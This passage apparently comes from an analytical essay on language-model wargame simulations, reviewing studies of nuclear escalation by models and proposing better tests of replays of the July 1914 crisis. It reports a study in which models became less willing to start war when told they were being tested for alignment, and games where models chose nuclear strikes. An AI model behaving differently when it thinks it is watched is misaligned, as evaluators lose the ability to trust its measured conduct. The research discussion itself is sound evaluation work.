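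These are the percentages of each model's games in which it reached three levels:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Counting both sides, Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. This figure probably overstates how often a model decided to use a nuclear weapon, because it seems to include every action worth 450 or more. Two of those actions are only threats, such as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. Payne notes three cases of such threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

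The figures also include accidents. When a model chooses a nuclear-level action, the program has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps higher, and a single step is enough to turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen actions scored at 725 and 950.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

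GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models, and its escalation typically peaked at 175, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight games and its typical peak was 900. On the last turn of one game, it wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

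### What the rules rewarded

Some of this follows from the scoring. After each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values, and a lead of five points wins the game. Every concession has a negative value, so a model that conceded would lose more territory than one that neither escalated nor conceded. The models did not know the values, but they saw the balance after every turn and could work out which kind of action gained territory.

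The unused concessions, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", are less puzzling given that a concession can't gain anything in the game. In July 1914 a concession could help, at least for a while. Serbia's conciliatory reply convinced even Wilhelm that the reason for war had gone, but in a replay, Payne's scoring would penalize Serbia for sending it.

The descriptions of the crises also encourage escalation. All seven attach severe consequences to weakness or failure, and the one about a feared first strike includes the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) warns that the findings do not carry over to the real world because the scenarios were so extreme. The accidents add to the pressure because they can only escalate the crisis, and the opponent cannot tell them from deliberate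 attacks. With a 10 per cent chance of an accident each, ten nuclear-level actions would produce at least one accident 65 per cent of the time.

However, the rules alone can't explain how far the models escalated, because they were the same for all three. In the scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities and finished in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

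Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. In two of them, the model was told that its state or regime might not survive. The most useful scenario here is a contest over mineral deposits, in which survival was not at stake. GPT-5.2 still reached values of 450 to 725 when that contest had a 15-turn limit. On turn 40 of a mineral game, where that limit can't have applied, Payne quotes the model still trying to avoid "a spiral into actual nuclear employment".

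This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, although one game is weak evidence. Whichever side held more territory at the deadline also took everything, and a deadline without that rule might have a much weaker effect.

### Whether the Cold War shaped the games

Payne's two leaders are a young, Harvard-educated president and a dramatic party leader of humble origins, so a model could easily associate them with Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne argues that such cues did not drive the results, because the models behaved differently from one another, lacked Cold War caution, and each kept its own style when playing either side.

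Switching a model between sides is a good way to find out whether it plays "the American" differently from "the Soviet", but it can't detect an effect that the cues have on both sides. Detecting that effect would require games without the cues, and all 21 games had them. Differences between the models can't show whether the effect exists either, because the cues could make all three more willing to use nuclear weapons and still leave one more willing than another.

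The argument also assumes that thinking of the Cold War would make a model cautious. The real crises ended without nuclear use, but strategists of the time wrote at length about how to use tactical nuclear weapons. Payne mentions this literature as a possible reason the models treated these weapons as usable. If that is right, the Cold War cues would have encouraged escalation.

Even the models' styles may come partly from the profiles. The party leader's profile describes an unpredictable person. Payne presents remarks about the value of unpredictability as typical of Gemini, but one of them came from a game in which Claude played both sides, according to its footnote. Payne's evidence therefore doesn't show how much the historical setting contributed. A proper test would keep the same forces, stakes and rules but remove any recognisable leaders or period.

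### Studies that find restraint

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 escalation scenarios written by experts. In each scenario, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

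The design gives a model much less reason to escalate than Payne's does. The model answers only once, so no opponent replies and it has no previous losses to recover. There is no territory score, and "no escalation" is always an option. But a single answer leaves out most of what happened between 23 July and 4 August 1914, when each government was reacting to what the others had just done.

The two sets of results are also closer than they look, because Payne counts games while Jensen and colleagues count answers. Before the last turn of a game, Payne's models chose an action worth 450 or more on 28 occasions. Even if both sides had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be only 70 of about 650 decisions. The rate per decision is therefore between 4 and 11 per cent, including threats against cities.

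Small rates also add up in a replay of 1914. Suppose that each of eight agents had a 2 per cent chance of declaring war in any round, independently of the others. Over six rounds, 62 per cent of runs would contain at least one declaration. Most runs can therefore end in war even if the agents almost always choose peace.

Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of adding two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. These increased the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8.3 for DeepSeek, but made no significant difference for five of the eight models. Which state the models advised mattered more. Averaged over all models, the share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in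 nuclear policy, but a country's name can still alter a decision when the situation is the same, which is another reason to disguise the powers of 1914.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, play a leader who could start a war to change another government's policy. The models rated their willingness to do so from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and all 20 models became less willing. They mainly gave less weight to the chance of success and to support at home, while their concern for civilian deaths did not clearly increase.

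A model may therefore show restraint in a questionnaire partly because it recognizes that it is being tested. WarAgent's phrase "virtual war game" could have the opposite effect by suggesting that nobody will get hurt and that fighting is the point. Chupilkin did not test that phrase, but the same design could do so by presenting identical facts with and without it.

Changes to the set-up can also reduce escalation within a multi-turn game. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) substantially reduced escalation in a recent study's wargame by adding two simple, non-technical interventions.

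### The model, its reading or its orders

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that the training text is a likely cause of the escalation. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and few authors have written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they mostly keep their doubts to private meetings. A model that learned from public statements would take the exaggeration at face value.

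There is some indirect evidence that the training texts matter. If they do, a model might decide differently in a language with a different literature about nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests that possibility. According to Jensen and colleagues, its main result is that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. But the training text can't be enough to cause escalation by itself, since GPT-5.2 had the same training in all of Payne's games and was restrained in some of them.

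League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the objectives of the game cause agents to escalate. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border. The agents set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The agents avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. In a second version, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the agents again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the agents used nuclear weapons.

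League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say the results cannot settle the question. If the third version kept the free-form moves, it at least shows that agents can reach nuclear war without being given a list of actions that includes it. The objective may have prompted the escalation, but the model also contributed, because a government told to settle a border dispute on its own terms could instead bargain, wait or build up its conventional forces. Payne's games also suggest that escalation depends on both the model and the situation it is given, since models with the same objectives behaved differently and GPT-5.2's behavior changed with the deadline.

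League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate some of these causes. It uses one model and one scenario, and varies whether the agents choose from a list and whether they receive an objective. They estimate that it needs a few hundred runs. With 75 runs in each of the four conditions, a rate of war near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, which is precise enough to detect a large effect. The experiment would not show whether other models react the same way, which they leave to a later study.

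Panda and Reddie also make the more basic objection that wargames are a way to study human judgement, so games between models provide evidence only about models. League and Dawson reply that wargames can study any decision-maker, and that future decisions will probably involve both people and AI. That is a reasonable defence of games about future crises, but every decision-maker in 1914 was human, so a simulation of that crisis is useful only to the extent that its agents resemble those people.

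League and Dawson also ran some Napoleonic games, in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They interpret this as the agents reciting history. In a replay of 1914, the same behaviour would look like an accurate simulation. To test for this, they propose starting from the exact historical record and changing it step by step until the agents stop following history.

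### Individual leaders

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace human players. People bring grudges and preferences to a game, and they forget things in ways nobody fully understands. Cohen thinks this makes a wargame more like a real conflict, where leaders are human too. Cohen adds that professional wargames study how players reach decisions more than how the game ends.

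July 1914 supports Cohen's point about individuals. Nicholas cancelled general mobilisation after Wilhelm's telegram, and his decision depended on the relationship between the two men.

League and Dawson, writing a month earlier, offer a partial answer, which is that human players vary in ways no experiment can control, whereas a researcher can write an agent's background into its prompt. But the agent may not act on that background. According to *AI Arms and Influence*, the models in Lamparth's study failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Payne did build a kind of forgetting into the nuclear games, with old moves fading from the record and betrayals lasting longer, but it works the same way for every leader.

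Running one model a thousand times doesn't supply the variety of a thousand different chancellors. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time.

### How a replay of 1914 could produce its own war

The instructions are the easiest feature to check. WarAgent's cautious prompt was enough to prevent war, so a replay should at least compare several wordings. It could also let the agents set their own aims, as League and Dawson did at first. An order to win would suit Conrad in July 1914 much better than Grey, who was trying to arrange a conference.

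The list of available actions can affect escalation more than the instructions do. One of WarAgent's seven kinds of action is declaring war. If eight agents each picked one of the seven at random in every round, they would declare war about seven times in six rounds, and only about 6 runs in 10,000 would have no declaration. It is therefore no achievement that war broke out in every default run. WarAgent's agents also cannot cancel a mobilisation, so that part of the simulation can only move towards war.

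Deadlines are harder to handle because some, such as those in the ultimatums to Serbia and Russia, are historical. A known last round is artificial, because no government in 1914 knew of a date on which someone would count up the results. Rivera and colleagues told their agents how long the simulation would last and reminded them of the turn number. If an agent in a 1914 simulation is told that round 6 is the last, it may attack then for the same reason GPT-5.2 did. A designer can avoid this by hiding the length of the run or ending it at random.

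The remaining feature is the adjudicator, the person or program that decides what the agents' moves lead to. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) borrows three types of adjudication from military handbooks. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules determine the result, as in Payne's games. In free adjudication, the adjudicators use their own judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication uses rules that a lead adjudicator can overrule. Rivera's simulation mixes fixed rules with judgement. Each action changes a nation's figures by a set amount, but GPT-3.5 describes how the action affects relations between the nations.

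In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), the adjudicator model has even more freedom. It combines the players' plans into a story of the next month or other period, and the story can include events that no player ordered, such as terrorism or civil unrest. In a replay of 1914, this model would have been trained on accounts of how the crisis ended. If the Austro-Hungarian agent decided to halt in Belgrade, the adjudicator might add a Serbian counterattack or a clash on the Russian border. The agents could then respond sensibly to a crisis that the adjudicator had made worse, and the log would show them escalating.

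Professional wargames use a method that would limit this. *Thumb on the scale* describes how several people estimate a move's chance of success, small groups use the median estimate, and the organisers record how far the estimates differ. Several models could do the same for a simulated July 1914. The median would reduce the influence of one extreme estimate, but not of a bias that all the models share, and they may share one because they were all trained on text about the war. Researchers could look for that bias by giving the adjudicator the same moves twice, once under the real names and once as an invented dispute, and counting how often it adds an incident that makes war more likely in each version.

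## How the choice of 1914 as the test case affects the result

Language-model agents that would go to war in almost any crisis also match the outcome of 1914. To find out whether a simulation's agents are like this, a researcher has to test them on crises that ended peacefully.

Testing agents only on crises that ended in war is a form of *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing cases by how they turned out. An agent that escalated to war in every crisis would pass every such test, so adding more wars would not fix the problem.

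WarAgent's three scenarios all ended in war. The Second World War scenario starts with the German invasion of Poland, so the war has begun before any agent moves. For ancient China, the reference list has all seven states mobilised. GPT-4 scored a perfect 100 for mobilisation there, but agents that mobilised in every situation would score the same. Hua and colleagues did not score declarations of war for that period, because the seven states were constantly declaring war on one another. The replay of the Cuban missile crisis has the opposite weakness, since agents that always make peace would match its ending.

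In WarAgent's runs with invented starting events, such as a naval incident, the agents sometimes keep the peace. But nobody knows how those events would have ended in reality, so the runs cannot show whether the agents keep the peace in the same situations where real governments would.

### Three crises that stopped short

A *comparison crisis* involves similar states and stakes to the test case but ended differently, so it can be used to check whether a simulation distinguishes the two. There were three good ones in the years before 1914. Wilhelm II, Franz Joseph and Nicholas II reigned through all three, and Grey was British foreign secretary throughout.

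| Crisis | What started it | How it stopped short of a general war |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia and Russia objected | Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation; Russia, still weak after its defeat by Japan, gave way, and so did Serbia |
| Agadir, 1911 | Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco while France was extending its control there | Britain backed France; Germany accepted French control in return for territory in central Africa |
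| Balkan wars, 1912–13 | Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire | A conference of ambassadors in London created Albania, which kept Serbia from the Adriatic; no great power joined the fighting |

An especially close parallel to July 1914 came just after the Balkan wars. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia eight days to withdraw its troops from Albania, and Serbia withdrew them. A simulated Serbia should therefore accept the 1913 ultimatum and reject part of the 1914 one. If it also refuses in 1913, its historically correct answer in 1914 is much weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate.

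The comparison crises can also test individual decisions. Zagare (2009), in *After Sarajevo*, notes that German support for Austria-Hungary was not automatic. Germany backed its ally in 1908–09, declined a request for contingent military support during the First Balkan War, and backed it again in 1914. A German agent that always supports Austria-Hungary would match the 1914 decision, but testing it on the First Balkan War as well would reveal the error.

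Zagare explains that Germany's choice was difficult because supporting Austria-Hungary risked a war over Balkan issues in which Germany had little interest of its own, but refusing might leave Germany without its only reliable ally. A good simulation should make its German agent weigh these two dangers and reach different answers as circumstances change.

The crises differ in length, which can distort a comparison. The Bosnian crisis lasted about 25 weeks and the July crisis about five. If agents had a 5 per cent chance of starting a general war in any week, regardless of events, they would start one in 23 per cent of five-week runs and 72 per cent of 25-week runs, so the Bosnian crisis would look far more dangerous. Using the same number of rounds for every crisis would remove this effect, but each round would then cover five times as much time in the Bosnian crisis as in the July crisis.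 Hua and colleagues had no fixed stopping rule and watched for events over roughly five to ten rounds. A researcher comparing crises has to fix the length of the runs beforehand, because a result of "no war" can only be interpreted over a stated period.

### Scoring four crises instead of one

The Brier score, used earlier for forecasts, works here too. For each crisis the researcher takes the share of runs that end in general war as the agents' probability of war, p. The result, o, is 1 for 1914 and 0 for the others. The score is the mean squared error over the N crises, so lower is better:

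B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

These are the scores for some invented agents:

| Agents | War in the three earlier crises | War in 1914 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to war | 100% of runs | 100% of runs | 0.75 |
| Never go to war | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Same rate in every crisis | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Tell the crises apart | 10% each | 60% | 0.0475 |

On 1914 alone, the agents that always go to war get a perfect score of 0, while those that tell the crises apart score 0.16. Across all four crises, the order reverses. The agents that always go to war are completely wrong on three of the four, so they average 0.75. The agents that tell the crises apart have one squared error of 0.16 and three of 0.01, so they average 0.0475.

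The useful baseline is a constant 25 per cent rate of war, which is the frequency of war among the four crises. Agents could match it without responding to anything in their briefings. Agents that never fight also do better than agents that always fight, but only because most of the crises ended without war. Reporting only an improvement over the agents that always fight would therefore set a very low standard.

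The score also depends on the number of runs. If the agents' true war rate in a crisis is p, estimating it from n runs adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected squared error for that crisis. With seven runs of each crisis, WarAgent's default, the discriminating agents would score about 0.066 on average, compared with about 0.049 with 100 runs of each.

More runs cannot make up for having only four crises. Agents whose war rates had nothing to do with the real danger would still have a one-in-four chance of going to war most often in 1914. A good score on these four crises is therefore weak evidence that agents capture what made 1914 different. A bad score is more informative, because agents that go to war in every run of all four crises have almost certainly not captured the difference.

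### One history

Using comparison crises does not resolve Thorson's objection that a faithful simulation can fail to produce an event that was never certain. If, on 28 June, a general war had a 30 per cent chance of breaking out that summer, a perfect simulator would show war in only about 30 per cent of its runs and would look wrong.

The single recorded outcome even favours a worse simulator. A simulator that always ends in war gave the real result a probability of 1, and the perfect simulator gave it 0.3, so on this evidence alone the first looks 3.3 times better. Before the event, the perfect simulator had the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.21 against 0.70, and it looks worse only because the less likely outcome happened. Zinnes had warned against relying on a single, possibly atypical case, and here such a case would lead a researcher to prefer the wrong model.

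The same problem affects the example with four crises. If the true chances of war were 30 per cent in 1914 and 10 per cent in each of the others, a perfect simulator would score 0.13. The agents with 60 per cent for 1914 scored 0.0475, which is better than the perfect simulator's score, although they were twice as likely to go to war in 1914 as they should have been. Such luck tends to cancel out over a large number of crises, but not over four.

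WarAgent produced war in all seven of its default runs. Whether that is a success depends on how likely war really was in July 1914, which is disputed. If the chance was 90 per cent, a perfect simulator would produce seven wars in seven runs nearly half the time. If it was 30 per cent, a perfect simulator would do so in only about one in 4,600 sets of seven runs, and WarAgent's result would be strong evidence that its agents were too warlike.

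### How likely was a general war?

Historians rarely put a number on that chance, but their explanations of the war imply very different ones. The highest follow from the German historian Fritz Fischer's argument in the 1960s that Germany deliberately provoked the war in a bid for world power. 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions* describes the dispute that followed as one over whether the German leadership had a systematic plan of conquest or acted mainly from defensive motives.

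There is good evidence that German leaders knowingly took a large risk. According to 1914-1918-online, they hoped a diplomatic success might break up the Franco-Russian alliance. The military leadership was convinced that Germany and Austria-Hungary could win a European war if one came instead. The generals expected Russia to grow stronger and wanted any war with it sooner rather than later. If German leaders actually preferred a general war to any peaceful settlement, war was very likely as soon as Austria-Hungary gave them the occasion.

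Germany passed up chances for a war in the comparison crises of 1911 and 1912, which is hard to explain under this account. Fischer's answer relied partly on a meeting in December 1912 at which Moltke called for war soon and Admiral Tirpitz asked for an eighteen-month delay. But another admiral at the meeting wrote in his diary that almost nothing came of it, and many historians doubt that it settled any policy. Bethmann Hollweg's attempts to restrain Vienna on 30 July are also hard to explain if he wanted a general war.

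A second group of historians blames a miscalculation that several governments shared. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) is the best-known recent version of this view. Both sides thought firmness would work. German and Austro-Hungarian leaders expected Russia to give way as it had in 1909, while Russian leaders had concluded from that humiliation that they should not give way again. If this is right, better information at the right moment, such as an earlier British warning to Berlin, might well have prevented the war, and the chance of war at the end of June could have been quite low. The main objection is that the leaders were not so ignorant, since they repeatedly discussed the danger of a European war and went ahead.

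Other accounts emphasise military plans. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, argued in 1984 that European leaders greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking first, which made every mobilisation look like the start of an attack and left little time for talks. The German plan is the strongest evidence for this view, because it turned mobilisation into an invasion of Belgium. But the belief in the offensive was just as common in 1908 and 1911, when no general war followed, so it cannot have been enough on its own to cause one. Defenders of the view can reply that the danger had grown, since in 1913 the German general staff stopped preparing its alternative plan to deploy mainly against Russia.

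On this view, the chance of war depends heavily on the date. It may have been modest until the last week of July and overwhelming once Russia ordered general mobilisation. Even then, the tsar's order was in a sense a decision for war, rather than a step that made war automatic because of military timetables. *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe* (Zagare 2009) cites Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the Russian government generally understood that full mobilisation would probably mean war with Germany.

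### A war unintended but not accidental

Zagare's own explanation uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. The game has two players, Austria-Hungary with Germany on one side and Russia with France on the other, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. The moves relevant to 1914 are:

1. Austria-Hungary and Germany accept the status quo or challenge it by attacking Serbia.
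2. Russia and France concede, respond in kind with a partial mobilisation, or escalate at once with a general one.
3. After a response in kind, Austria-Hungary and Germany either stop, which leads to a negotiated settlement, or escalate.
4. If they escalate, Russia and France either back down or escalate too, and a continental war follows.

An example with invented numbers that fit Zagare's ranking of the outcomes shows how beliefs determine the result. For Austria-Hungary and Germany, let a Russian concession be worth 5, the status quo 4, a Russian retreat at the last step 3, a negotiated settlement 2 and a continental war 0. A continental war is their worst outcome, so nobody in this example wants one.

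Suppose they expect to stop at step 3 if Russia resists. If they think Russia will concede with probability c, challenging the status quo pays when

5c + 2(1 − c) > 4

which means c must be above two-thirds. If Russia unexpectedly responds, they have to decide whether to escalate. With q as the probability that Russia will then escalate too, escalating pays when

3(1 − q) + 0q > 2

which means q must be below one-third.

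Zagare argues that German and Austro-Hungarian leaders came to disagree about something like q. At the start of July both expected Russia to stand aside. By 29 July Berlin thought Russia would probably fight and wanted to stop, while Vienna still thought Russia was bluffing and went on. Even on the night of 31 July, after Russia had ordered general mobilisation, Conrad telegraphed to Moltke that Vienna was "not sure yet whether Russia is merely threatening". The war was not an accident, because it followed from deliberate choices, but it was unintended in that the leaders who made them expected a smaller conflict.

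This account explains both the Bosnian crisis and 1914, which counts in its favour. In one equilibrium of the game (a set of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only its own), the challenger always makes its demand and the defender always concedes, as Russia did in 1909. Zagare also published the general model in 1990 and did not design it for this crisis. But the explanation depends on a disagreement between Berlin and Vienna, which the model treats as one player, so Zagare has to drop that assumption at the decisive point.

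The model also does not give a probability of war. Zagare concludes that a European war was not inevitable but that the status quo was unlikely to survive, and these claims are compatible with almost any probability. The status quo could also have ended in a third Balkan war confined to Austria-Hungary and Serbia. The argument that the crisis was avoidable also assumes that Vienna and Berlin preferred the status quo to a negotiated settlement, an assumption Fischer would have denied.

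The disagreement is a reason for a simulation to report war rates from several starting dates. If military plans were decisive, the rate should jump when a run starts after the Russian order of 30 July. If miscalculation was decisive, giving the Austro-Hungarian agent accurate information about Russia on 20 July should greatly lower the rate. These runs would show which explanation fits the agents' behavior but not which is true, since the models were trained on all these historians' work and may follow the most familiar explanation.

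### Hindsight in the profiles

A designer who knows that war broke out in 1914 can make war more likely in the simulation without mentioning it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the underlying effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group was not told how the war ended, and each of the other four was told that a different outcome had happened. All participants then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage.

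People who had read that the British won gave that outcome an average probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 34 per cent from people who had read no ending. The reported outcome also changed which facts in the passage they considered relevant. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

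The change in relevance is the more serious problem for a simulation, because writing a country profile mostly means deciding which facts are relevant. A designer who knows that Germany invaded Belgium is likely to remember Germany's army, its naval ambitions and Wilhelm's speeches, but may leave out its retreat over Morocco in 1911 and its refusal to promise military support in the First Balkan War. This is the briefing-selection leakage that Ghosh described.

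The country profiles in WarAgent clearly show hindsight. Hua and colleagues describe German foreign policy as "geared toward aggression and military expansion" and British leadership as pragmatic and stoic. Many historians would accept some version of the first description, but using it means the simulation starts from Fischer's position in the dispute. A profile could just as accurately describe Germany as afraid of encirclement. The German government had learned from a spy in the Russian embassy in London that Britain and Russia were discussing naval cooperation, which it took as confirmation of that fear.

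Hua and colleagues also give naval rivalry a large role and include a British "Arms Race Act" that required two new warships for every German one. Britain had a policy of outbuilding Germany but no law of that name, and by 1914 Germany had returned to strengthening its army. The naval race is prominent in accounts of how the war came about, which may be why the profile emphasizes it.

It is hard to predict how much a few words of framing in a prompt will change the result, or even in which direction. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play out the American attempt to acquire Greenland, with roles for the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. When the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, the share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. When it stressed international law and Greenland's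 right to self-determination, the share was 10.9 per cent. Describing Russia as a spoiler lowered escalation from 22.2 to 16.1 per cent, although Adl and Williams had expected it to rise.

These percentages come from 2,572 games in English. In their own check, Adl and Williams labelled 317 of the games as output from a mock program instead of a real model, and another 70 as uncertain. Together, these are 15 per cent of the games. If they were spread evenly over the conditions, they could account for at most 15 of the 18 percentage points by which the coercive wording raised escalation, so some of that effect must be real. The effect of describing Russia as a spoiler is only six points and could come entirely from the mock games.

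Comparison crises help to show whether a country's profile is biased toward war. If Germany is "geared toward aggression" in 1914, it should presumably have the same description in 1908 and 1911, when the same emperor ruled under the same constitution. If the agents then start a general war in all four crises, the profile is probably too strong. If the designer uses the phrase only for 1914, the profile already includes the outcome that the test is supposed to produce.

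A better method would be to build the profiles for each crisis entirely from publications that predate it. *The Statesman's Year-Book* printed figures for every country's population, trade, army and navy each year, so the 1908 edition could be used for the Bosnian crisis and the 1914 edition for the July crisis. This would stop the designer from choosing figures to fit the known outcome, though it would not settle how to describe a government's intentions.

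### Who takes part and when the clock starts

WarAgent includes the Ottoman Empire and the United States, although neither declared war in the summer of 1914. They seem to be included because they later fought in the war. A designer in June 1914 might have chosen Romania and Bulgaria instead. Just before the assassination, the Austro-Hungarian foreign ministry was preparing a memorandum that was largely about how to deal with those two states.

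Russia shows how difficult it can be to choose which countries to include. Any historian would include it, and a replay without it could not end as 1914 did. But Zagare quotes Samuel Williamson as saying that Austro-Hungarian policymakers in July "acted as if Russia did not exist". In WarAgent, the Austro-Hungarian agent sees Russia on the list of countries from the first round, and a prompt asks it to identify potential enemies. This draws its attention to a danger that the real ministers neglected. The designer could keep the Russian agent in the run but leave Russia out of the questions put to the Austro-Hungarian agent.

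The starting date affects who appears to be the aggressor. In a replay of Agadir, Germany makes the first hostile move if the run begins with the arrival of the German gunboat on 1 July 1911, but it is responding to a French move if the run begins in May, when French troops occupied Fez. Similarly, WarAgent starts on 28 June 1914, with Serbia held responsible for a murder. A run that started in October 1912 would give the agents the whole quarrel over Serbia's expansion, including the times when threats had worked.

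A late start also removes peaceful paths. By 23 July the German promise and the ultimatum are fixed, so the agents can no longer choose a milder demand or a quick strike that the other powers might have tolerated. The war rate should be higher from that date even with perfect agents. A researcher comparing 1914 with Bosnia should therefore start both at the same stage, such as the day of the first public demand, rather than start 1914 at the assassination and Bosnia just before the settlement.

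### The disadvantage of a famous case

Researchers choose July 1914 partly because its documents let them check an agent's reasons in unusual detail. The war that led governments to publish those documents also produced an enormous literature, which models have learned from. As a result, models are more likely to have learned the reasons behind decisions in this crisis than in any other.

The earlier crises are less famous but still well documented. The Austrian collection of diplomatic papers begins with Bosnia in 1908, and the German and British ones go back further. All three have the same editorial biases as the 1914 volumes, but a researcher could test motives for Agadir or the Balkan wars much as they could for July. The earlier crises are therefore more useful than a crisis from another century that ended peacefully.

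However, comparison crises do not help detect recall. Agents that recognised all four crises and remembered the endings would fight in 1914, make peace in the others and have a Brier score close to 0. Researchers would hope for the same result from agents with excellent judgement. Changing the facts in the profiles, as suggested earlier for WarAgent, would help tell the two apart. For example, a researcher could describe the Bosnian crisis with a Russia that had fully recovered from its war with Japan, which should make the crisis more dangerous.

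A model trained only on text up to 1913 has a less obvious version of the problem. It may know how Bosnia, Agadir and the Balkan wars ended, but it cannot know how July 1914 did. If it predicted peace for the first three and was less certain about July 1914, it would get a good Brier score even without understanding any of them.

### Sampling from a list of crises

A researcher could draw a sample of crises from an existing list instead of choosing famous ones by hand. The best-known list comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project, which studies how decision-makers cope with a threat to their values, time pressure and an increased likelihood of fighting. Its *Version 16* covers 512 crises and 1,131 crisis actors between 1918 and 2021.

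A random sample of crises would include many that ended without war, and most of the sample would be far less familiar to a model than July 1914. A good result would also be much less likely to come from luck. If 4 of 20 sampled crises ended in war, agents with war rates unrelated to the real outcomes would rank those 4 above the other 16 only once in 4,845 attempts.

The list starts in 1918, so it contains neither July 1914 nor any of its three comparison crises. Agents that did well on the list would have shown some general ability to tell dangerous crises from safer ones, which makes a result for 1914 more credible. But they might still not understand the Europe of 1914, with its mobilisation plans and two blocs of great powers. Many of the listed crises took place under the threat of nuclear weapons, and few involved so many great powers at once.

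The main list still has a milder selection effect, because it includes a dispute only after it has become a crisis. Agents that turn ordinary quarrels into crises could do well on such a sample, so a fair test should also draw on the project's separate dataset of "near crises". The project also lists 109 one-sided crises from 1918 to 1994, in which one state believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. Testing agents on these would show whether they assume that every opponent is as alarmed as they are.

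Researchers may want equal numbers of wars and peaceful endings, since wars are scarcer and more informative, but they then have to correct for the extra wars in the sample. Suppose a fifth of all crises end in war, and agents go to war in 80 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. In a balanced sample, 73 per cent of the crises in which the agents go to war would really have ended in war. In the full list, only 40 per cent would. Without the correction, a balanced sample would make a warlike simulation look much more reliable than it is.

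Scoring the sequence of events needs more detail than the main files contain. For example, the project's data on pairs of states do not record which state acted against the other, and the state listed first is the one with the lower identification number. Gartzke, Lindsay and colleagues (2022) introduced ICBe, which codes the project's written crisis narratives event by event. ICBe could supply reference lists for sequence match without a new archival search for each crisis. But scholars wrote the narratives after the crises ended, so hindsight may have influenced which events they included. The project also publishes summaries of the crises online, and recent models' training data may well include them.

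Researchers have used the dataset for a simulation like this at least once. Adl and Williams match the eight actions in their Greenland game to the project's categories of events, then compare the models' behaviour with that of real governments in territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This is sensible because the Greenland crisis was still going on and had no outcome to compare with. But their paper describes the comparison only briefly and gives no results, so it provides no evidence yet that the models behave like governments.

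A comparison of overall frequencies would be weak evidence even if the frequencies matched. Suppose that governments escalated in half of the disputes and the agents in half of their games. The frequencies would match even if the agents escalated in exactly the situations where governments held back. To rule this out, a researcher would have to give the agents the individual crises from the dataset and compare their decisions with the governments' case by case. Adl and Williams instead ran one scenario under different framings. They also had no human players in the same game, and they name a matched human baseline as the strongest next step.
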